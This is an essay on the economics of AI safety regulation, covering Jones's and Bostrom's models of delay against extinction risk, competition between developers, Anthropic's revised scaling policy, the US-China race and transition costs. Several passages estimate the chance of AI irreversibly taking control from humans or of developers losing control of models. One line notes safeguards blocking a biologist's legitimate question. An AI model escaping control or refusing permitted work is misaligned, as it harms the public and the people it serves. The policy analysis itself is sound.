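The best argument against strict safety rules is that if they slow AI down, the public may lose medicines, scientific discoveries and income worth far more than anything the developer loses. These are external benefits, and a regulator that counts harm to outsiders should count them too.

A paper from the Cato Institute makes this argument about state and local AI laws. According to the paper, a rule's short-run cost is what the government spends to administer it plus the output that businesses forgo, and its long-run cost is the products that nobody develops because of it. The paper cites projections by Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions that AI could raise the world's output by 2% to 10% within a few years. In a world economy of roughly $110 trillion, that is $2.2 trillion to $11 trillion a year.

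Those figures estimate everything AI might add, not how much of it a law would take away. A law that reduced the gain by 1% would cost between $22 billion and $110 billion a year, but nothing in the projections supports choosing 1% over 0.01%. The Cato paper also accepts that not all regulation will halt innovation, and it argues that laws covering more uses of AI have larger opportunity costs. Frontier laws cover only a few companies, but thousands of other businesses build on those companies' models, so a delay to one model can hold up many products.

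The public's share of AI's value is probably much larger than the developers' share. Ritchie and colleagues expect competition to keep prices down and leave most of the value with users, though they offer no measurements. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. They estimated that in 2024 it was worth $97 billion more to American users than those users paid, while developers' revenue from them was roughly $7 billion. The gap is wide, though people's answers to such questions are unreliable and developers' revenue has grown enormously since 2024.

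If these estimates are even roughly right, a developer's lost profit can badly understate what a delay costs the public. But the public loses only what the new model would have added to the models people already have. Six weeks of the $97 billion is about $11 billion, so if a new model would have made AI 10% more valuable to American users, a six-week delay would cost them about $1.1 billion.

Ritchie and colleagues conclude that governments seeking AI's economic benefits should focus on helping people adopt it rather than on lowering barriers to advanced development. That makes sense for models that already exist, but nobody can adopt a model before a developer has trained it. They also note that too little safety can deprive the public of these benefits. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did lasting damage to Americans' trust in nuclear power, and a large AI disaster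 could damage trust in AI in the same way.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, compared these benefits with the risk of human extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI before switching it off, and keeps the gains made by then.

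Another year of AI is worth the risk if 10% more consumption is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything. Society should stop using AI once a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts from a ratio of six, based on American estimates. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, society should run AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If the extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% risk of extinction. Economists regard both assumptions as reasonable, so the model can't settle how much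 risk a government should accept. But it shows that the promise of higher incomes may justify much less risk than it seems to.

When Jones assumes that AI also reduces death rates, the acceptable risk of extinction rises sharply, because people are then risking years of life to gain more years of life. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years, a person who cared only about their expected years of life would accept a risk of almost 50%.

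### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes this reasoning much further. He asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

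Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence is launched successfully, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy when the chance of success times 1,400 is more than 40. On these assumptions, people should accept any risk of failure below 97%.

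That figure assumes that nobody can wait for a safer launch, but Bostrom's next model allows waiting. In one case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk of disaster starts at 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth of its current level each year, or two percentage points in the first year. The average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year of waiting. The benefit and harm of waiting balance when the risk of disaster has fallen to about 19%, so the best delay is 8.1 months. By Bostrom's formula, that delay adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, so launching a few months earlier or later would make almost no difference.

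If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people alive today would die during the wait, but the average person's chance of reaching the long life would still rise from 50% to 64%, because the launch would be much safer.

The result also depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, and the only alternative were never to launch, they should reject any immediate launch with a risk above 33%. If they could wait, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of nearly 11 years in the 20% case.

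Bostrom leaves future generations out of these models. If they count, the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first, since humanity would survive the individual deaths that occur during the wait. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would remove it. The best delay is then about 29 years, by which time the risk from the launch has fallen below 1%. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

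| Change to the 20% case | Best delay |
|---|---|
| No change | 8.1 months |
| People discount future years of life by 3% a year | 2.6 years |
| People discount by 3%, and life after success is twice as good | None |
| The risk starts at 50% | 9.4 years |
| Success gives 60 years of life, not 1,400 | 10.8 years |
| Future generations count, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 29 years |

The fifth and sixth rows extend Bostrom's reasoning to cases he did not tabulate. The delays range from zero to 29 years, so the models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a date.

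Bostrom says his analysis does not imply any particular policy. His rough advice is to move quickly until superintelligence is technically possible and then be ready to pause before using it widely, because researchers will learn most about its safety once they have the real system to study. In eight scenarios with a 20% starting risk, the best pause at that stage ranges from none to 1.3 years. His paper is therefore a poor argument against testing a finished model, but a better one against slowing research years earlier.

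### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, whom many living people care about. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but the gap between 1% and Bostrom's 97% is so large that his guess could be far off and still count against the model.

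Haggstrom's main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. The comparison with surgery makes the omission worse, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission. A developer that launched based on its own estimate of the risk would be deciding for everyone.

Some readers on the forum LessWrong made similar criticisms. One argued that Bostrom's reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another reader defended the focus on living people, arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complicated moral view and would not endorse that part on its own. He also said that the analysis could help whoever makes the decision, just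 as knowing the odds helps a patient.

Another problem is that the simplest model doesn't account for who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk of disaster can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 96% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years of life. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, so the launch would be worthwhile under the simplest model. Hardly anyone would agree, because the survivors' extra years don't benefit the people who died.

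Even without such an extreme case, a delay affects people differently. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while young and healthy people can wait longer. A regulator that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour a shorter delay. Anyone who justifies a strict rule by outsiders' interests also has to count the interests of outsiders who are dying of diseases AI might cure.

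### Benefits lost and benefits postponed

Suppose AI would help find a drug that saves 1,000 lives a month for 20 years, until a better one replaces it (these figures are invented). If a safety rule delays the drug by a month, 1,000 people die who would have lived, but everyone who falls ill later still gets the drug. If the rule makes the company abandon the research and nobody else takes it up, all 240,000 people the drug would have saved die.

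Arguments about opportunity cost often oppose a rule that would only delay a product by citing the larger loss of never having it. The long-run cost in the Cato paper comes from products that never appear, so it applies to rules that make projects unprofitable or illegal. A 30-day wait before release would rarely do that to a frontier model. A delay can still keep products from appearing if it discourages investors, or if a temporary ban becomes permanent, which is one of Bostrom's worries about a pause.

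Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day can mislead in the same way. Over the 90-day wait in the first draft of Trump's executive order, it adds up to about 15 million deaths. The wait would cause that many deaths only if the delayed model would have ended all death on the day of its release. For an ordinary frontier model, the loss is whatever it would have added to medicine in those 90 days.

A developer can meet many safety duties while it keeps selling its models, including publishing its safety framework, preparing transparency reports, reporting incidents and admitting a yearly auditor. The public loses almost nothing from these duties beyond the work they require, so concern about delayed cures is no reason to weaken them. Most of the duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws are of this kind.

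Security can cause delay, as it did when Anthropic put off pretraining. Amodei proposes that developers wait before using a new model for capability research, which would delay later models but not the sale of the current one. By contrast, when a safeguard against dangerous requests blocks a biologist's legitimate question, the biologist loses that help until the safeguard changes.

Holding back a finished model postpones its benefits, but testing it can sometimes shorten the wait. Unlike a fixed waiting period, testing lets the launch date depend on the results. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a cautious society that can't test its system waits 6.3 years before launching. With tests, it launches after an average of 4.2 years, at a slightly higher risk, because good results let it stop waiting. In another scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cut the risk at launch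 from 15.1% to 11.5%.

A regulator can also reduce the public's loss without reducing the developer's by the same amount. It could let hospitals and drug researchers use a model under supervision while delaying general sales until test results are in. Patients would keep much of the medical benefit, but the developer would still lose most of its sales for those weeks.

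## Does competition justify weaker standards?

A developer can accept that a safeguard is worth its cost to society and still object to paying for it when its rivals don't. This argument has a commercial form and a national one. In the commercial form, a careful company loses customers, staff and influence to a careless one, so its care does little to make the industry safer. In the national form, a careful country loses its lead in AI to a rival state, usually China, which then builds the most powerful systems on its own terms. The two forms need different answers because a government can impose the same rules on every company in its territory but can't impose them on another state.

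### Two firms and one safeguard

Suppose two firms each earn 10 units a year and a safeguard costs 1 unit. A firm that adopts it alone also loses 3 units to its rival, because the safeguard slows its releases and some customers leave.

| | Firm A earns | Firm B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts | 10 | 10 |
| Only A adopts | 6 | 13 |
| Both adopt | 9 | 9 |

Adopting the standard alone costs A 4, but a rule that binds both firms costs each of them only 1. Three-quarters of A's cost comes from acting alone. That is a good reason for A not to adopt the standard voluntarily, but it supports a common rule rather than no rule. If A would still object to a rule that also binds B, its objection is to the remaining cost of 1.

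Without a rule, neither firm adopts the safeguard, because each earns more without it whatever the other does. Neither would ask for the rule either, since both earn 9 with it and 10 without. But suppose an accident at one firm would damage public trust in both, so that each safeguard saves each firm 0.75. If both adopt the safeguard, each now earns 10.5. Both firms therefore want the rule, yet each would still earn more by leaving the safeguard to the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how a developer can sincerely ask for a law requiring a safeguard while choosing not to adopt it voluntarily.

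The firms could try to agree privately instead, but agreements between rivals to hold back their products can raise concerns under competition law. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) address this problem for AI companies in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

The loss from acting alone may be smaller than 3. Amodei believes in a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practices put pressure on its competitors. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If a safeguard attracts staff worth 2 to the firm, adopting it alone costs 2 instead of 4. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei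 also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, which speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

### A foreign firm outside the rule

Now suppose there is also a foreign firm that the rule doesn't cover. With A and B both bound, customers who dislike the safeguard's effects can leave only for the foreign firm. Let f be the fraction of the 3 that each domestic firm loses to it, so that the rule costs each domestic firm 1 + 3f. If the foreign model is too weak to attract any customers, f is 0 and the cost stays at 1, but if it is a perfect substitute, f is 1 and the cost is 4, the same as when a firm adopts the safeguard alone.

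When customers switch to developers abroad, some of the risk also moves abroad. Suppose every 10 units of earnings bring 3 units of expected harm to the public without the safeguard and 1 unit with it.

| Fraction lost abroad (f) | Cost to each domestic firm | Foreign firm's gain | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| One third | 2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2.8 |

Even in the last row, the rule prevents 2.8 of harm and the two safeguards cost only 2. A government that cared equally about everyone in the world would keep the rule, because the foreign firm gains the 6 that the domestic firms lose. One that counted only its own citizens would reject it, because adding that 6 brings the cost to 8. So foreign competition is a valid objection, but its strength depends on f.

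A government can lower f without weakening the safeguard by applying the rule to everyone who sells in its market, as the EU does with the AI Act. The foreign firm then has an advantage only in other countries. This works less well if the foreign firm publishes its model's weights, as several Chinese developers do, because anyone can download the model. Governments can also adopt the same rule together. In his three-step plan for slowing AI, Amodei wants democratic governments and industry to govern the pace jointly before the United States seeks wider coordination with China.

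### How developers treat rivals in their own policies

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. If a model's abilities outran those safeguards, Anthropic had promised to pause or delay, even if other developers did not. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

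Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if others don't.

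Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. They appear in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its significant lead |
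| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic announced in the autumn that it had met its threshold for such a speed-up, so the first two commitments may already matter in practice.

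Neither of them covers a close race with a careless competitor. Adopting the safeguard costs 4 in that case in the two-firm example, so one would expect a company to leave it uncovered. The gap is also dangerous, because neither company would be bound to slow down. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and its decision to put off pretraining in November shows that it will sometimes slow down alone.

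Conditional promises can work if competitors make them to each other and can check whether the others have acted. In the version of the example where two safeguards raise both firms' earnings to 10.5, A could promise to adopt the safeguard if B does. B would then choose between earning 10.5 with both safeguards and 10 with neither, so it would adopt. But A has to be able to see what B has done, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies. Independent auditors who reported on every developer would make such promises more useful, and would also check compliance with the law.

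OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let competitors' conduct affect their safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on what others do.

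This reasoning is stronger for some dangers than for others. A criminal who wants help with a weapon can use whichever model refuses least, so one developer's refusals achieve little if an equally capable model will help. But a developer can reduce the risk of accidents on its own. Suppose two developers each run a 1% yearly risk of losing control of a model. If one eliminates its risk and the other does nothing, the total falls from about 2% to 1%. That gain disappears only if the safeguard also drives enough business or research to the other developer to double its risk.

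Critics mostly attacked Anthropic's change as a broken promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who pushed for the change, defends it by saying that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if others did not make similar commitments. The writer accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Under the same post on LessWrong, a critic replied that the old text clearly stated when Anthropic would pause. If the commitment had always depended on other companies, the critic argued, Anthropic could have said so. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider any developer's safety commitments worthless.

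The critics are right that Anthropic replaced an unconditional promise with a conditional one. This weakens the case for relying on company policies instead of law, but not the case for law itself. Anthropic gave the lack of effective regulation as one of its reasons, and it believes the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers. A legislator who cites Anthropic's retreat as proof that developers cannot afford strict standards is mistaken, because the retreat is an argument against one company adopting such standards alone, not against requiring them of all developers.

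### Binding the right companies

A common rule can fail if it binds the wrong companies. Developers sometimes suggest that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. A game-theory paper on AI regulation examines this choice using two kinds of company, a general-purpose creator that builds an AI model and a domain specialist that adapts it for a use such as medicine. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both, with strict penalties for falling short. The creator then decides how much to invest in safety and performance. The specialist improves both and sells the product, and the two companies split the revenue.

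The paper finds that, across a wide range of settings, a weak standard imposed mainly on specialists can make the product less safe than no standard at all. Stronger standards on both companies can improve safety and leave both better off.

A simpler version, with invented numbers and without performance, shows how this can happen. Each unit of safety in the finished product earns each of the two companies 4, because customers will pay for it. A company that adds x units pays x²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Without a rule, each company adds 4 units, so the product has 8 and each company's profit is 4 × 8 − 8 = 24.

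Now the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 7 units. This rule makes the product less safe, even though the market provided 8 units without it. The creator knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall, so it adds nothing and its profit rises to 28. The specialist adds all 7 units, and its profit falls to 3.5.

Suppose the regulator instead requires 6 units from the creator and 12 in the finished product. Each company adds 6 and earns 4 × 12 − 18 = 30, which is more than it earned without a rule. Each company's spending on safety also raises the other's revenue, but neither takes that into account when it decides alone. Under the rule, each company knows the other will spend more too. But if the regulator required more than 12 units from each, both would earn less than with no rule.

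The companies gain in this example because customers pay for safety. They would gain much less from preventing catastrophes that mainly harm outsiders, although the rule might still be worth having to protect those outsiders. The creator and the specialist are also partners, so the result doesn't show that two competing frontier developers would both profit from stricter rules. The result does count against moving duties from developers to the businesses that use their models, which a government might otherwise see as an easy way to protect developers from foreign competition.

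### The American lead over China

The national form of the argument has been influential in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President Vance's warning at the Paris AI summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The administration has accepted some precautions, but not a binding limit on speed. Trump signed the June order on government access to new models and the voluntary White House accord, and his government has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

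This position has a serious case behind it. If Chinese developers led the field, American law would not bind the developers of the most capable models, and American companies could no longer study the most advanced systems while building them. A government may also fear military defeat or coercion far more than lost sales. In the example, the foreign firm's gain of 6 cancelled the domestic firms' loss, but few Americans would accept that a gain in Chinese military power cancels a loss in their own country's.

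The size of the United States' lead over China determines how cautious it can be without falling behind. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the lead at about four to eight months. The group estimated that if American developers halted completely, China would need about a year to catch up. Catching up would take longer than the lead itself because much of China's progress comes from American discoveries and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. These are rough estimates from a group that favours slowing down. If a year's halt used up the lead at an even rate, each month of halting would shorten it by about 10 to 20 days, and a six-week halt by every American developer would shorten it by two to four weeks.

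Most of the duties in the state laws don't require developers to halt anything, so competition with China is a poor argument against them. It is a stronger argument against rules that impose long waits or take a large share of computing power away from research.

Poor security can make competition a reason to slow down. AI Futures Project notes that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state's spies. If a developer races to build a much more capable model, China may therefore steal it soon afterwards. If the developer slowed down and used the time to protect its weights, the United States might have a larger lead when such models arrived.

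The AI Futures Project still lets competition weaken the standard. It proposes that the government limit risk to the level the United States can reach while staying ahead, tighten the limit if China regulates too, and relax it if China speeds up. In the group's illustration, the chance that AI irreversibly takes control from humans is 75% at full speed and about 40% if the United States alone regulates carefully. With three developers, the lower figure means allowing each an average risk of roughly 1% a month. The group calls this enormously high and contrasts it with the American limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Anyone who accepts these figures has a strong reason to seek an agreement with China, because the group expects that an agreement could gain years, compared with about one year if the United States acts alone.

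Abiri, a law professor, thinks the national argument, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," fails on its own terms. He disputes three assumptions behind it, including that speed produces a lasting lead. He argues that because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, a country that gives up safety for speed gets only a brief advantage. This is persuasive if AI continues to spread as it has so far. But if the first country to automate AI research could pull far ahead, a few months might matter a great deal, and past gaps between models can't rule that out.

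Abiri also rejects the assumption that deregulation speeds up innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and he cites research on environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This supports his view of rules in general more than any particular rule for AI, because a clear rule can still cause delay, such as a required 90-day wait.

His best argument is against the assumption that deregulation makes a country more secure. Weak safeguards can give a country's enemies better tools for cyberattacks and propaganda, and later for biological weapons. A race to build superhuman AI may end with systems that nobody controls. The country that removed the safeguards would suffer these harms too, so its government can't dismiss them as affecting only foreigners.

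Amodei accepts the national argument up to a point. He opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he wants to protect the lead with export controls on chips instead of weaker safety rules. According to thezvi, he supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an estimate that Huawei would have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to the same article, Chinese developers remain close anyway because of chip smuggling and the use of American computing power through foreign data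 centres.

If export controls work, they weaken the competitive objection to safety rules, because a longer US lead over China leaves more time for testing. They may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The United States would be asking China to slow down with it while trying to keep China behind, which gives China a reason to refuse.

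### Do established companies want rules to keep rivals out?

Some opponents of regulation accuse leading AI developers of wanting strict rules because their competitors can't afford to follow them. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than newcomers can. The economist George Stigler argued more generally in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

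In the two-firm example, suppose a newcomer would take 1.5 from each established firm but can't afford the safeguard. A rule that costs each established firm 1 and keeps the newcomer out leaves both of them 0.5 better off. They would support the rule even if the safeguard did nothing for safety.

Frontier laws are a weak barrier to entry because they exempt most newcomers from the heavier duties. In its policy, Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. And a company that can spend billions on chips will not give up over the €1.41 million that The Future Society estimated it would cost to evaluate and document a large model. Expensive security or a long wait before release could be a bigger obstacle. Export controls also deserve suspicion, since they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

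Established companies can also benefit from a rule that is too weak, if it replaces stricter ones. In autumn 2026, someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the company wants any override to be narrow and tied to a stronger national standard. He added, in the statement Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the draft left liability, child protection and whistleblower laws to the states, and that Anthropic would revise it. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

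A company can profit from a safeguard that the public also needs, so its self-interest doesn't make a proposed rule bad. A legislator can judge the rule without guessing at motives by asking whether the safeguard reduces risk, whether a cheaper one would work as well, and whether the company asking for the rule would have to change anything itself. The draft bill's critics worried mainly about what it would take away from the states, and Congress could remove that part while keeping the duties on developers.

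## How should the one-off costs of transition be counted?

Even a rule that binds every competitor costs each of them something to adopt. The one-off part of that cost, called the transition cost, makes the rule's first year look expensive, so developers often cite it when they ask for relief. To judge such a request, a legislator needs to know how much of the cost the rule causes, how many years to spread it over, and whether the developer could have foreseen it.

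### What a developer pays only once

| Transition cost | What the rule causes | Could the developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding security | Only work the developer would otherwise have skipped or done later | Yes, because developers have long known that thieves want their models |
| Retraining or withdrawing a model on sale | The profit the model would still have earned | Partly, if the developer's own tests had shown the danger |
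| Hiring | Recruitment and training, but not salaries, which recur | Yes, once a bill looks likely to pass |
| New test systems | The cost of building them | Mostly, though not the exact tests |
| Investments that lose value | The part of the fall that the rule brings about, not the market | Yes if the danger was public knowledge, less so if it was new |

Developers would do much of the security work without a rule, because a stolen model costs them money too. A rule only brings that work forward. If it makes a developer spend $100 million on security now instead of in two years, it costs the developer two years' interest, worth about $13 million today at 7%.

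A developer that has to withdraw a model loses only what the model would have earned from then on. The developer may cite the huge sum it spent on training, but that money is gone whether or not the rule applies. Anthropic's two releases in autumn 2026 came seven weeks apart. At that pace, a withdrawn model may have had only weeks left before its successor took most of its customers.

Test systems may not be a one-off cost. Models soon become too capable for a benchmark to test them well, and a developer that has to build a harder one every year should list the expense as recurring.

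When an investment loses value, it is easy to count the loss twice. If a rule lowers the value of a data centre by $500 million because the data centre will earn less, the $500 million already includes the lost earnings.

### Spreading the cost and postponing it

A developer that spends $300 million on secure facilities can use them for more than a year, so the cost can be spread over the years the rule lasts. At 7% interest, with equal payments at the start of each year, $300 million comes to $107 million a year if the rule lasts three years, $40 million if it lasts ten, and about $20 million if it is permanent.

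Suppose a permanent rule costs the industry that $300 million once and another $50 million every year (the figures are invented). If the government postpones the rule by a year, the industry avoids that year's $50 million. It still has to pay the $300 million, but a year later, so it could set aside about $280 million today and let interest make up the rest, saving about $20 million. The delay saves about $70 million in all, a fifth of the $350 million that a lobbyist could accurately cite as the rule's first-year cost.

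Meanwhile, the public goes a year without the rule's protection. If the rule guards against an accident that would do $100 billion of damage, the $70 million saving is 0.07% of that. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if the rule would have reduced the chance of the accident that year by less than about 0.07 percentage points.

The $70 million is also the rule's annual cost when the one-off part is spread over its life. If costs and benefits stay the same from year to year, a permanent rule is worth adopting now if it prevents more than $70 million of expected harm a year, and waiting won't make it worthwhile if it prevents less. A one-off cost alone is therefore no reason to delay a good rule. Delay can be justified only if costs or benefits will change.

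The price of complying might change. If better tools would cut the one-off cost to $200 million within a year, the industry could set aside $187 million now to cover it instead of spending $300 million. Waiting would then save $113 million on the one-off cost and $50 million on the recurring cost, or $163 million in total.

| Situation | Saved on the one-off cost | Saved on the recurring cost | Delay pays if the rule would cut that year's risk by less than |
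|---|---|---|---|
| Costs stay the same | $20 million | $50 million | 0.07 points |
| The one-off cost falls to $200 million | $113 million | $50 million | 0.16 points |
| The $300 million has to be spent again every five years | $68 million | $50 million | 0.12 points |

A rule that cut the yearly chance of the accident from 0.5% to 0.3% should start at once in all three cases. A rule that cut it by only 0.1 percentage points should start at once if costs stay the same, but wait a year if the price is about to fall. The interest rate matters much less than the price. Raising it from 3% to 15% raises the threshold in the top row only from 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points.

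A developer that promises a lower transition cost next year should have to explain where the saving will come from. Cost forecasts often miss cheaper methods, but firms have little reason to look for those methods until a rule is final. A legislature can give them one by passing the rule now with a later start date. If it postpones the decision instead, it may face the same $300 million estimate a year later.

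### Kaplow's argument against relief

Besides delaying a rule, a government can compensate those who invested before it, or exempt what they already own (grandfathering). Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that such relief is usually inefficient. He saw a change in the law as a business risk much like any other. Investors who expect to bear the loss will plan for it, and relief removes their reason to do so.

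Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares transition relief to government aid after floods. If the government pays for flooded buildings, people build too much beside rivers, because they keep the gains from building there while taxpayers cover the flood losses.

The same thing could happen with AI security. A developer planning a data centre might be able to include strong protection for $20 million now or add it later for $100 million. If a future rule will apply to every data centre, including the protection now saves money on average once the chance of such a rule exceeds one in five (ignoring interest). If the developer expects the government to exempt existing data centres, including it now never saves money. The government then finds that most data centres lack the protection and that adding it would cost five times as much as including it from the start, which makes the exemption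 look reasonable.

An exemption also hurts developers that prepared. One that spent the $20 million early should gain when the rule takes effect, because its rivals have to spend $100 million to catch up. If the government exempts the rivals, the early spending earns nothing. Kaplow thinks gains and losses from a new law should usually be treated the same way, but notes that most arguments for compensating the losers have little bearing on taxing the winners.

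One reason to compensate people for transition losses is that a sudden loss can ruin them. Kaplow replies that insurance and widely held shares generally spread such losses better than the government can. An insurer that can see how much a customer has invested in a risky place will charge more for a larger investment, so the customer still has a reason to be careful. This argument is stronger for a large developer's outside shareholders than for an employee whose savings are mostly in the company's stock.

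Kaplow's reasoning can even support making a rule retroactive. If a product was dangerous all along and regulators have only just found out, its maker should ideally have produced less of it from the start. A maker that expects to pay for past harm has a reason to look for the danger before regulators do. This incentive could matter a lot in AI, because developers know more than regulators about their own models. But if the product became harmful only because the world changed, a retroactive charge would punish the maker for a decision that was sensible at the time.

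All of this assumes that new rules are mostly improvements. If a government bans a useful product by mistake, companies that anticipated the ban will have made too little of the product, and relief that weakens the ban's effect does some good. Kaplow answers that investors' foresight helps on average as long as governments are right more often than not. Someone who expects most AI rules to be mistakes has little reason to accept his conclusion.

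If a government does offer relief from a ban by paying cash compensation, everyone at least has to stop making the dangerous product. Grandfathering lets existing producers carry on. A delay also lets new producers start, and some may rush to invest before the deadline. Kaplow suggests that a slightly weaker rule that starts immediately is often better than a delay that gives the same relief. The last steps towards the ideal standard usually add the least benefit, so a rule at 90% of its ideal strength may lose only about 1% of its net benefit, while an equivalent delay loses about 10%.

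This challenges the idea that transition costs should affect only a rule's timing, but only if developers can comply by degrees. A developer can start by monitoring 90% of its risky activity, but protecting 90% of a network may achieve little if thieves can get in through the rest. A permanently weaker rule would also keep sacrificing some benefit long after the transition ended, so the government would have to tighten it later.

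### Reliance, fairness and expectations

The most familiar reply to Kaplow is that companies relied on the law as it stood. He considers this circular, because whether people can reasonably expect compensation when laws change depends on whether governments usually provide it. Those expectations therefore can't settle whether governments should compensate people.

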